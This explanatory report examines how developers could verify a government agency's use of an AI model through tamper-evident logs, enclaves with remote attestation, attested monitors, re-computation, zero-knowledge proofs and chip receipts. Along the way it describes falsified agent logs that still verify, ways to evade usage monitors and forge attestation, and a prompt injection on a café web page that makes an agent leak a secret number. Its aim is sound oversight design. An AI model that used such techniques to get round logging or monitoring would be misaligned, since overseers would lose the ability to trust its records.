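Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify even when the log is false. They studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent, carry out its tool calls and write its log, and made one falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written, but the hash chain still verified on all 28.

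An agency could also hand over an incomplete log in good faith, because the software that keeps the log can fail to record some entries. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs were missing tool calls that the model had made.

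Even careful readers can't reliably tell whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people whether the logs had been altered. One model spotted 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another spotted 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, spotted 37% of the altered logs.

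Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a more general limit. The log is identical whether the agency ran no forbidden sessions or ran one and left it out, so no examination of the log alone can distinguish the two cases. Signatures, hash chains and lodged hashes don't help, because they cover only what the agency submitted.

Even a complete log may contain false information. An analyst could type a false warrant number into a session, and the log would record it as typed. Zhao recommends checking approvals against the records of whoever grants them, which here would mean the court's list of warrants.

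### How to find missing sessions

The most reliable way to find a missing session is to compare the log with a record that somebody else wrote. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between harness and model in a separate ledger that the harness couldn't change, then looked for anything that appeared in only the log or only the ledger. In a test on new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The company that supplied the model had also stored all 708 requests, and its copies matched the ledger exactly.

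A cloud company that hosts the agency's model could keep that second record. But if the agency hosts the model itself, it controls both records, and the method relies on whoever runs the ledger being honest. An inspector would then have to check records kept outside the agency. For example, if phone companies answer the agency's requests for subscribers' names, their records might show a request that is missing from the agency's log.

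A second record may reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. Zhao gives an invented example of a firm whose signed log lists three emails from its AI agent, while the mail server recorded four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its usual software, or an employee might have used the account. An auditor would need another record to determine which happened.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a simpler check, which is to number the records of an agent's important actions and treat any gap as a failure. If the agency deleted record 500, the log would jump from 499 to 501. But if the agency switched logging off for a whole session, no records would be numbered, so there would be no gap. The agency could also restore an old backup and reuse the later numbers undetected, unless an outsider had already received some of them.

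A stronger rule would make logging a condition of getting an answer. Certificate Transparency was designed so that browsers would eventually reject unlogged certificates, forcing issuers to log them all. Chrome began enforcing such a rule in 2018. A model's software could likewise refuse to answer until the log returned a signed receipt for the prompt. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which a separate machine decides whether an agent may use a tool and logs every decision.

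The comparison with browsers is limited because browser users want the check, which protects them, while the agency may want to avoid it. Unless the hardware enforced the check, the agency could remove it from software it runs itself. The military would probably also object to the rule, since a fault in the log could stop the model during an operation.

Bills and power records can show whether the log accounts for all the work the computers did. If a cloud company bills for every token and the agency leaves the 200 forbidden sessions out of the log, the log will fall exactly 1 million tokens short of the bill. Power records are much less precise. Even if power use tracked tokens to within 1%, the log could omit 50 million of the quarter's 5 billion tokens, enough for 10,000 sessions, without the power records revealing it.

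The agency could also replace each forbidden session with an invented, harmless one of the same length, so the totals would match. An inspector could rerun some of the logged prompts to check, but models often give different answers to the same prompt.

### Reviewing a log without exposing it

The agency may have good reason to keep most of its log secret, as Italy's intelligence agencies reportedly did when Paragon offered to check how they had used its spyware. A contract could require a sealed log, in which the software encrypts every session and someone outside the agency controls the keys. The contract would also state when the log must be opened, such as after a credible allegation that names a victim and a month.

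Schneier and Kelsey worked out how to let a reviewer read only part of a log. Each entry has its own encryption key, and a trusted party decides which keys to give the reviewer. The reviewer can read the entries those keys unlock and confirm that the whole chain is intact, but can't read or change the rest. An inspector still couldn't search ordinary encrypted text for a reporter's name. The trusted party would have to run the search, or the software would have to leave a few labels readable, such as the date and the analyst's department.

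The trusted party could be a neutral custodian. Emirdag proposes a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, who keeps the chain of records and issues a receipt for each one. The records can contain hashes in place of sensitive text. The custodian can still see when an agent was active and how often, so this information needs as much protection as the content.

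The proposal also acknowledges that a custodian who colludes with the customer can help it invent or suppress records. This is a serious problem on a classified network, where the custodian needs a clearance and may well be another part of the same government. The contract could reduce the risk by dividing the keys between two bodies, such as an inspector general and a court, so that neither could open the log alone.

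A custodian also doesn't have to keep people's personal data forever. The software in *aiAuthZ* can erase the text of old entries while leaving their hashes in place, so the chain can still be verified. The agency could delete its phone records after two years and still show how many sessions it had logged, though not what they contained.

### How many sessions to sample

An inspector can also read a random sample and leave the rest of the log closed. If a log of *N* sessions contains *K* forbidden ones, a random sample of *n* sessions misses all of them with a probability of about

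(1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one forbidden entry, the chance of drawing none has to fall to 5%. For the agency's log, that takes the sample of about 14,900 entries given earlier. A quick estimate is 3 divided by the forbidden share, or 3/0.0002 = 15,000.

| Forbidden sessions among 1,000,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
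| 2,000 | 1,500 | 250 hours |
| 200 | 14,900 | 2,500 hours |
| 20 | 139,000 | 23,000 hours |
| 1 | 950,000 | 158,000 hours |

Random sampling is therefore good for finding widespread abuse but almost useless for finding a single session about one reporter. The figures also depend on the inspector recognising a forbidden session when reading it.

Classifier scores can make the sample far smaller. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 5,189 of the agency's sessions, including 190 of the 200 forbidden ones. An inspector who sampled only flagged sessions would need about 80 for the same 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden session, and could read them in about 13 hours. But the agency would have to run the classifier honestly and lodge the scores along with the sessions.

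The agency should lodge the root and tell the inspector how many sessions the log contains before the inspector draws the sample. Otherwise, the agency could rewrite just the sampled sessions before lodging the root. Proving that all 14,900 sessions belong to the log would take less than 10 megabytes of hashes.

A contract term that treats missing logs as a breach would help here too. A sample of 14,900 sessions would contain about three forbidden ones on average, and without this term the agency could claim that it had lost the logs of those three.

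The inspector could then give the developer only the totals, such as "14,900 sessions read, no breaches found". From that result, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 200 of the logged sessions were forbidden, but it couldn't conclude that none were.

Inspectors cannot find a session by sampling the log if the agency never logged it. If the agency switched logging off for all 200 forbidden sessions, its log would contain only the other 999,800, and an inspector who read every one would find no breaches.

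### Software and draft standards

Some of the software for tamper-evident logs already exists. Ojewale and colleagues propose a design with three layers, which capture events, store them in a chain and help auditors search them. The log also records human decisions, including who approved a use, who waived a rule and why. At the agency, it could show that a manager had allowed analysts to use the model on phone records, even if nobody had kept the analysts' conversations.

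Under the design, an organisation that can't share its logs could give the developer a signed pointer to an entry, along with a hash and a few harmless details. An inspector could later confirm that the entry matched. The design also allows a neutral party to run a shared log for several organisations.

Ojewale and colleagues released a small, working open-source version. It keeps the chain in an ordinary file, so the file's owner could rebuild the chain or cut off the latest entries unless an outsider held a recent hash. They suggest using an outside timestamping service for stronger protection. They also warn that a busy system can produce millions of records, and that a log shows the order of events but not what caused them.

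Standards for these logs were still unfinished in September 2026. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, had drafted rules on AI agents' identity that require tamper-evident records. The minimum record in that draft includes the action an agent requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met the minimum could show that the agency's agent had searched a subscriber database without showing whose number it had looked up.

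Individuals have submitted drafts to the IETF, which doesn't mean that the organisation endorses them. One of these, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026, revised in August), proposes a common format that stores hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text.

Common agent software falls well short of these proposals. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept logs that only allowed additions, but the frameworks themselves wrote those logs.

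It is unclear whether any AI developer has agreed with a customer to store hashes of the customer's log with a third party. Any such terms would probably be in a private contract or redacted, like the oversight section of OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War.

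## Can hardware attest how a model was used?

An agency that runs a model itself can remove the logging from its software and hand over a log that looks complete. Some chips make this harder to hide because they can produce signed evidence of which software they started. A developer could use that evidence to check whether the agency's machine started a version that still had the logging.

### Trusted execution environments

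On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read and change anything in memory, including a log entry that a program is about to write. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area that the machine's owner can't access. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access by all other software, including the operating system. Intel and AMD sell server processors whose enclaves can hold a complete virtual machine, which is enough room for the software that runs a language model.

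Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with a protected mode. Software in the processor's enclave checks that the GPU is genuine and then exchanges only encrypted data with it.

*Double Blind Evals*, a paper on confidential safety testing, explains that trust in a chip's evidence starts with the manufacturer, which burns unique secret numbers into each chip and vouches for the chip with its own keys. If the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles those keys, nobody can rely on the chip's evidence (*Double Blind Evals* (2026)).

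### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the invented agency's contract requires it to run an approved package, consisting of the model, the program that serves it and a monitor that logs every session. Remote attestation lets the developer check from a distance that the agency's machine started this package:

1. The developer, the agency and an inspector agree on the package, and each computes the hash that it should produce. This is the expected value.
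2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software as it loads. The combined result is the measurement.
3. The developer sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The chip puts the measurement and the random number into a report and signs it with a secret key.
5. The developer checks the signature against the chip's certificate, then follows the chain of certificates back to the manufacturer.
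6. The developer compares the measurement with the expected value.

The measurement is a hash chain like the one for logged sessions, so if the agency changes one line of the monitor, the final value no longer matches. The random number stops the agency from reusing a report from a day when it ran the right software. *TrustMee* (2026) points out that the developer also has to choose the expected value without relying on claims in the evidence it is checking, because a dishonest machine could supply false claims that lead the developer to compare against the wrong value.

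A match shows that a genuine chip started the approved package, but not what anyone used the package for. The measurement is the same whether an analyst pastes in a foreign agent's phone records or a reporter's, because the analyst does so after the software has loaded.

The approved software could also have flaws, so somebody has to review everything inside the enclave, from the firmware and operating system to the monitor. Even a small program can depend on a lot of other code. In one system described below, a tool that checked 184 lines for possible leaks had to examine 41,622 program statements, most of them in software libraries.

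### A monitor inside the enclave

The developer can learn how the model is used only if the approved package includes a monitor that reports on it. The monitor sits between the analysts and the model, so every request passes through it. When the monitor starts, it creates a signing key inside the enclave, and the attestation report includes the matching public key. The developer can then use the public key to check that a log entry came from the approved monitor.

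*KNOX* (2026) applies attestation to individual steps. The hardware signs a record of each model call, each monitor decision and each time the monitor stops a run. It also signs the policy the monitor applied, so the operator can't substitute a more permissive one afterwards.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example of an attested monitor. People who use somebody else's AI agent can check a signed report to confirm that the operator ran the advertised safety filter. In tests, the checks caught all 210 attempts to alter the filter's code, the signed report or the agent's answer. A user can check a report in about 5 milliseconds without contacting the machine that ran the filter.

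But in the safety tests, the filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. Its code also had to be public so that users could verify it, which lets a dishonest operator practise getting past it. The agency could test different wordings until its analysts knew how to avoid a flag. A secret classifier would be harder to evade, but an agency would be reluctant to run secret code on a classified network. An inspector whom both sides trusted could review the code for them.

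The monitor could keep the logged text encrypted and release only a count of flags at the end of each quarter. As with Claude Gov's risk scores, the developer would learn little from the count alone, because most of the flags would be false alarms.

It would be more useful for the monitor to report how many analysts had drawn more than 20 flags. That number would be five in the earlier example, but almost certainly zero for an agency with no forbidden sessions and purely random false alarms. It would reveal nothing about any case. However, the monitor would have to get the analysts' identities from the agency's login system, which is outside the enclave, so the agency could hide the five by spreading their sessions across other accounts.

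### Three designs, and who checks whom

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for regulators and users to check a developer's model. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and an auditor sends encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed score without revealing the model or the tests. Users can later get a signed statement that a particular answer came from the model that received that score.

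The prototype ran a small Llama model on an AWS server, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave couldn't use a GPU, so it processed only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Running the model there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as on a processor without an enclave and 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a processor without an enclave. At those prices, the agency's 5 billion tokens would cost $290,000 a quarter in the enclave and $6,000 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

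The second design is closer to the problem here because outsiders check a government agency. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public research funder that uses a model to help score applications. A rejected applicant may want proof that the funder applied the declared model and scoring rules to the submitted file. But the funder wants to keep the rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them.

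For each application, the enclave would sign a bundle containing:

- hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the full input that the model received
- the measurement of the software, including the scoring rules
- the model's output and its hash
- a timestamp from an outside service

An auditor could check the bundle against a public list of approved measurements. Bicakci warns that the funder would have a conflict of interest if it maintained that list. Bicakci also says that attestation can't show that the model made a good decision or that the scoring rules were fair. Bicakci didn't build a prototype, so the overhead hasn't been measured.

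The invented agency could use the same idea to preserve some evidence of purpose. If the monitor required the hash of a warrant for each session, an inspector could later ask for the warrant and check that it matched, so the agency couldn't substitute one written after the session. An analyst could still attach a genuine warrant for a different person, so the inspector would have to compare the warrant with the session.

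In the third design, customers check an AI provider. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built CORDE (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026). It keeps a customer's data inside an enclave unless the software first records what it is about to send out, to whom and why. The customer can read these records later.

In one demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and later asked it for a café's opening hours. A hidden instruction on the café's web page made the agent send the number to an outside address. The agent's answer mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user had evidence of it because the log included the request containing the number.

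The researchers also ran 723 tasks on an H100 in protected mode. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside tools matched an entry in the log. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 seconds without it.

| Design | Who checks whom | Compared with | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Auditors, regulators and users check a developer | The same model without an enclave | 2.2 times the cost per token |
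| Jin and colleagues | Users check an agent's operator | The same agent without an enclave | 34% more time on average |
| Bicakci | Applicants and auditors check a public funder | No prototype | Not measured |
| Shiina and colleagues | Customers check an AI provider | The same agent in an enclave, without the log | 0.44% more time |

CORDE's figure is so low partly because it excludes the enclave's overhead, but it does suggest that the logging itself adds little overhead. CORDE's log accepted about 877 entries a second. At 20 entries for each of its 1,000,000 sessions, the agency would average fewer than three a second.

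CORDE logs only what leaves the enclave, not every use. That log could still help persuade the agency to accept a developer's monitor, because the agency would have a complete record of what the monitor sent to the developer.

### Tying the model to its monitor

Attestation covers only the machine that produces the report. The agency could run the approved package on one server and an unmonitored copy of the model on another. To prevent this, the developer can encrypt the model and release the key only to an enclave running the monitor.

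Schnabl and colleagues' prototype handles keys in much this way. The enclave creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation report. The developer checks the report, then encrypts the model so that only that enclave can decrypt it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* similarly proposes keeping weights encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU.

In CORDE, the service that keeps the log also holds the key to a customer's saved conversations, and it releases the key only to an enclave that runs the approved software and writes to that same log. Without this rule, a provider could write to one log and show the customer another, and both would pass attestation.

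A developer could also make the key temporary. Suppose the agency normally uses 5 billion tokens a quarter. The monitor could erase the key after 6 billion tokens unless the agency had produced a signed report for the period. A token limit would work better than a date, because the agency controls the machine's clock. The monitor would also need protection against the agency resetting the count by restoring an old copy of the monitor's memory. CORDE's designers assume that the operator can't do this.

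If all of this worked, it would come closer to ensuring a complete record than any log kept by ordinary software, because the model couldn't run without its monitor. The agency could still run the 200 forbidden sessions on a different model, perhaps one with open weights, but that wouldn't break this developer's rules. Detecting those sessions would require receipts for the work of every chip the agency owned.

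### Carrying the evidence out by hand

On an air-gapped network, people would have to carry the messages in both directions:

1. The developer sends in a random number, on paper or a disk.
2. The enclave produces a small file with the random number, the measurement, the flag count and the latest hash of the log.
3. Officials examine the file and carry it out.
4. The developer checks it and encrypts a new key for that enclave.
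5. Someone carries the new key in.

The files are small enough to fit on almost any medium, but officials have to be sure that the files contain no secrets. They can easily read a flag count, but a signature looks like random characters and could conceal a message. The agency would therefore want its own engineers to review the monitor's code and confirm that the file always has the same fixed format.

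Restarts are another difficulty, because an enclave's memory, including the key, is erased when the machine loses power. If the replacement key has to come by courier, a short power cut could leave the agency without the model for days. The agency could keep a separate key server on its network to check the enclave and reissue the key, but the agency would control that server too.

Software updates change the measurement, so each one needs a new expected value and another review. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about safety systems built on confidential computing, Tetali lists updates, trust boundaries, appeals and incidents as unsolved problems. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure.

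A military customer would find the possibility of being locked out the hardest condition to accept. A key that expires would give the developer the kind of off switch that the Department of War feared Anthropic had. If a developer insisted on such a key, the Department might well call the developer a supply-chain risk.

A contract could soften this by giving a spare key to an inspector general, who could release it in an emergency and would have to tell the developer afterwards. Or the developer could release a permanent key once, at installation. The model would still run only with its monitor, but the developer would have to rely on the contract to get the monitor's reports.

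### The customer has the machine

These protections are weakest against someone who can open the server. Schnabl and colleagues cite three published attacks on enclaves from 2021 to 2025. An attestation report covers the firmware, so a developer can refuse machines with known flaws but can't screen for flaws that only the customer knows about.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that an attacker with physical access and inexpensive equipment could extract the keys that some Intel processors use for attestation. The attacker could then produce convincing reports for software that wasn't running in an enclave. Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't designed to stop such physical attacks.

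That exclusion makes sense for a cloud company's customers, who mainly worry about software attacks and trust the company to guard its buildings. But an agency that runs its own model guards the building itself, so if the agency is the suspect, it has as much time as it needs to tamper with the machine. Bicakci notes that states may be able to forge evidence that ordinary attackers couldn't.

If a single attack succeeded in extracting the model's key, the agency could also keep an unencrypted copy of the weights and run it without the monitor indefinitely. The developer could refuse to supply the next version, but only if it discovered the attack.

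The parties could reduce the risk by putting the machine in a building that somebody else controls, or by sealing it and having an inspector check the seals. They could also require matching evidence from two manufacturers' chips, so that forging a result would take attacks on both. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that using more kinds of hardware makes the model easier to steal, since any one broken enclave can leak it.

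An attested monitor would be much stronger evidence about individual staff than about the agency's leaders. The leaders might be able to order a laboratory to take a server apart, but an analyst tracking a former partner almost certainly couldn't.

### What companies sell

Companies mostly sell confidential computing as a way to keep the provider from seeing customers' data. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing on isolated hardware, where OpenAI can't read them. If such a service reported nothing about use, attestation would prove to customers that the developer couldn't see how they used the model.

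The same hardware can also run software that reports limited information to the developer. OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, which sends OpenAI alerts without the text. Each alert reveals only a limited amount, but Shiina and colleagues note that nobody has settled how much the alerts could reveal in combination. That combined information is useful for verification, so a customer and a developer would want different limits on it.

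Apple and Google have also built private AI clouds for their own services. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises both for depending on proprietary hardware and proposes an open design that runs on chips other companies can buy. Mistakes in the surrounding software can weaken such a system even if its enclaves work. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, security reviewers found a flaw in Meta's private AI cloud that could have let a malicious server identify individual users.

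For models on customers' premises, the closest product is probably Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which Google began offering in 2025 for customers' own data centres, including air-gapped ones. It can run on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, which protects the customer's prompts and keeps the customer from copying or altering the model.

Google and Nvidia advertised this as protection for both sides' secrets, not as a way for Google to check how customers used Gemini. No developer appears to have announced an on-premises product that makes the model's key depend on a usage report. Much of the hardware for one is already on sale, but the customer would have to let a monitor run and send its results off-site.

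## Can proofs or re-computation check use without exposing it?

If the agency replaced its 200 forbidden sessions with invented ones before it lodged the log's hash, neither the hashes nor the token totals would reveal the swap. To catch it, an inspector would need to know whether the model produced the logged answers, and the agency would want to reveal as little else as possible. Researchers have developed tools for problems like this, mostly so that customers can check AI companies. An inspector can rerun logged requests, ask for a mathematical proof about them, or compare the log with reports from the chips.

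### Rerunning logged requests

In re-computation, an inspector reruns a sample of logged requests on the stated model and compares the results with the log. This should reveal answers that somebody wrote by hand or generated with a different model.

Even an honestly reported answer often fails to match a re-computation exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. On a GPU, that order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model, always taking the most likely token, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs.

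Their own method allows for this noise. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random part. If the host uses a known seed, a checker can reuse it. The checker feeds the logged prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, which is faster than writing a new answer, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. On honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens match. Where they differ, the checker measures how far the logged token scored below its own choice, then averages these gaps over many tokens.

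Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, focusing on its performance when false alarms were kept to 1% or less. It detected almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, when a host had secretly used a cheaper 4-bit version of the model. Smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the method couldn't reliably detect a slight change in the randomness setting when the honest hosts used different types of GPU.

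Rerunning the 14,900 sessions in the inspector's sample would mean processing about 75 million tokens, or 1.5% of the agency's use for the quarter. If the method wrongly rejected 1% of honest sessions, it would raise about 149 false alarms in a sample containing about three invented sessions. Requiring a larger mismatch before rejecting a session should reduce the false alarms, because a handwritten answer would probably differ from the model's choices much more than a 4-bit version's answer does. The contract could also require fixed hardware and software that always adds numbers in the same order, so that honest reruns would match exactly.

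The agency could get around all of this by paying for only 200 extra sessions. For each forbidden session, its staff could ask the model something harmless and log that genuine session instead. Every logged answer would pass the rerun.

Rerunning the model also exposes the text to whoever does it. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that a checker needs the model's weights, the readable text and the seed. To limit this exposure, an inspector could work inside the agency's network, or the rerun could happen in an enclave that releases only a pass or fail. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a client reruns parts of a company's computation inside an enclave and accepts small numerical differences.

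### Checking a provider and checking a customer

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets users check, for example, whether a provider is secretly running a cheaper model or overstating its token count. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After the answers arrive, the auditor reveals itself and asks the provider to prove how it computed them. The provider has already committed to a record of each computation, so it can't change the record once it learns of the audit.

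The auditor needs only about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, even if each test detects a bad answer only 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers from an honest provider would fail a test. They extrapolated that rate from a statistical model because they ran only thousands of requests. Checking one answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but the provider checks so few answers that its service slows by less than 1%.

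Most of these advantages disappear when the customer is the suspect. The agency runs the right model correctly, but its analysts break the rules through what they ask it. An auditor can't discover that by sending its own requests. The violations are also far rarer, at 0.02% of sessions instead of 10%. With the same 1% chance of recognising a bad session, an auditor who wanted a 95% chance of catching the agency would need about 1.5 million tests, which is more than the agency's total number of sessions.

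The motives differ too. Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats to save money, which is worthwhile only if it cheats often, whereas the agency might gain a great deal from a single session about one reporter.

An inspector could still use secret tests to check the agency's logging. For example, the inspector could run 300 harmless sessions from an ordinary analyst's account, then look for them in the log. If the agency were dropping 1% of sessions at random, the inspector would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But an agency that switched off logging only for the five analysts who broke the rules would pass this test.

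### Proving a fact about text nobody sees

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain that the software first rewrites a computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, *C*. The prover then shows that it knows a secret input *w* that satisfies

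*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *x* is the public input and *y* the public result. In the agency's case, *w* would be the text of a session, *x* would include the log's root, and *y* would be the verdict of a classifier.

The agency could use such proofs to show that every logged session had passed the classifier:

1. The agency lodges the root of its log with the developer.
2. The two sides agree on a classifier and a threshold, and lodge a hash of both.
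3. The agency runs the classifier on each logged session. It creates a proof that the text belongs to the log, that the classifier is the agreed one, and that the score is below the threshold.
4. The developer checks the proofs without seeing any text.

Even an honest agency would fail this test if it were taken literally, because the classifier in the earlier example wrongly flags about 5,000 permitted sessions. It would be better for the agency to prove that it has given a cleared inspector every session above the threshold. The inspector could then read those sessions, and the developer would know that the agency hadn't withheld any, though the proof covers only logged sessions.

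Scaramuzza and colleagues offer a framework for such audits, in which an organisation first writes down the audit's purpose, the stage it concerns (data, training, answering requests or live monitoring), the item to be checked and the type of proof. They recommend proofs that are small, need no back-and-forth between the two sides, and don't depend on secret setup numbers that somebody could use to forge them. Avoiding back-and-forth would be especially useful on an air-gapped network, where a courier has to carry every reply.

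They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, where confidentiality matters most, while sampling or trusted hardware can require fewer resources for a constant stream of requests. The proofs cover only precisely defined computations, so an auditor still has to decide whether the results comply with the law.

### What proofs cost

Proofs for language models take much less computing than they used to, but still far more than generating the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

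Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a reply. FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves, but doesn't hide the data.

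Another way to save work is to prove only part of a run. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to every intermediate result, then proves a few parts picked at random. In the paper's test on a 70-billion-parameter model, a single false part had a 3 in 161 chance of being picked, or about 1.9%. Someone other than the prover has to choose the sample, because otherwise the prover could keep trying until the sample missed the false part.

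| System | Model | Measured cost | Hides secret data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Sampled proofs | Llama-2-70B | 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 parts | No |

At Sable's price, proving all 5 billion of the agency's tokens would cost about $78,000 a quarter and occupy about 14 GPUs for the whole quarter. A classifier can be much smaller than the main model, and if costs fell in proportion to size, proofs for one with 1 billion parameters would cost about $2,400. But cost and speed depend heavily on the software and hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a different system proved a 0.27-billion-parameter model at 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary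 processor. At that speed, one machine would need about 167 years to prove a quarter's use.

A classified network would need proofs that hide the data, which rules out Sable as it stands. Solberg warns that Sable's proofs reveal details of the computation, and that about 19,000 of them would be enough to expose a model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg reports that by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. That is very little of a long answer, but it could be enough for a classifier that outputs a single word. FlashProve's tests used passages of 1,024 tokens, so the agency would have to split its 5,000-token sessions.

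Getting the proofs off the network would be another problem. FlashProve's proofs are about 18.8 megabytes each, so a million would total about 19 terabytes. Officials couldn't easily check that so much random-looking data contained no hidden messages. An inspector inside the network could check the proofs instead and release only the result, but the developer would have to trust the inspector.

Most of these systems also require a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version matched the original model's first choice of token 86.3% of the time. A customer might not accept that change in its main model, but it would be less of a problem in a classifier, because the two sides could test the whole-number version and use it from the start. Song's system can prove parts of an ordinary run without this conversion, though a separate classifier would need its own commitment.

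### Receipts from the chips

A proof about the log can't rule out sessions on a machine that the agency never mentioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips keep track of their own work. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second processor, which would monitor everything going in and out. Tampering with the case would erase the keys that the second processor uses to sign its records. Remote attestation shows which software a machine started, whereas these records would cover what the chip did afterwards.

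For each piece of work, the second processor would issue a signed receipt describing the input data and how the chip processed it. Chips could combine their receipts to reveal only a total, or only that it was below some limit. Receipts could also show that a chip had applied particular safeguards when running a model, so the developer could learn whether the agreed classifier had checked each request.

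Petrie and colleagues call the next step compute accounting. The receipts for a group of chips have to add up to the chips' full capacity for the period, including idle time. Suppose the agency's machines could process 6 billion tokens a quarter. If their receipts cover 5 billion tokens of logged work and enough idle time for the other billion, no capacity is left for secret use.

Even a small accounting error could hide many sessions, though. If the accounting is accurate only to within 3%, the agency could hide 150 million of its 5 billion tokens. That is enough for 30,000 unlogged sessions, 150 times the number of forbidden ones. The 200 forbidden sessions used only 1 million tokens, so the accounting would have to be accurate to within 0.02% to reveal that they were missing. Converting computation into tokens that accurately would be hard, because a token late in a long session takes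 more computation than an early one.

Matching individual receipts to log entries would be far more precise. Petrie and colleagues suggest that receipts could include hashes of the data used to train a model. If receipts for ordinary sessions also included hashes of their data, a session run with logging switched off would leave a receipt with no matching entry. This would also reveal when a harmless session had been logged in place of a forbidden one, because both would leave receipts.

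The design would work only if every chip that could run the model issued receipts, and the agency might own older chips that didn't. Petrie and colleagues think it is technically feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also expect inspectors would need to visit the chips occasionally.

### What the answers were for

If these techniques worked as intended, a developer could learn which model had written the logged answers, roughly how much work the agency's chips had done, and whether an agreed classifier had checked every logged session. The developer still wouldn't know why an analyst wanted an answer. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't observe malicious intent or identify who really benefits from a computation.

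For claims too vague to check automatically, one proposal is to have a representative of the checking side examine detailed receipts in a controlled room and take away only a conclusion. In the future, the representative could be an AI agent. At the agency, it could read the sessions alongside the case files and release only a one-word verdict. A proof could then confirm that the agreed agent had reached that verdict, but not that the verdict was right.

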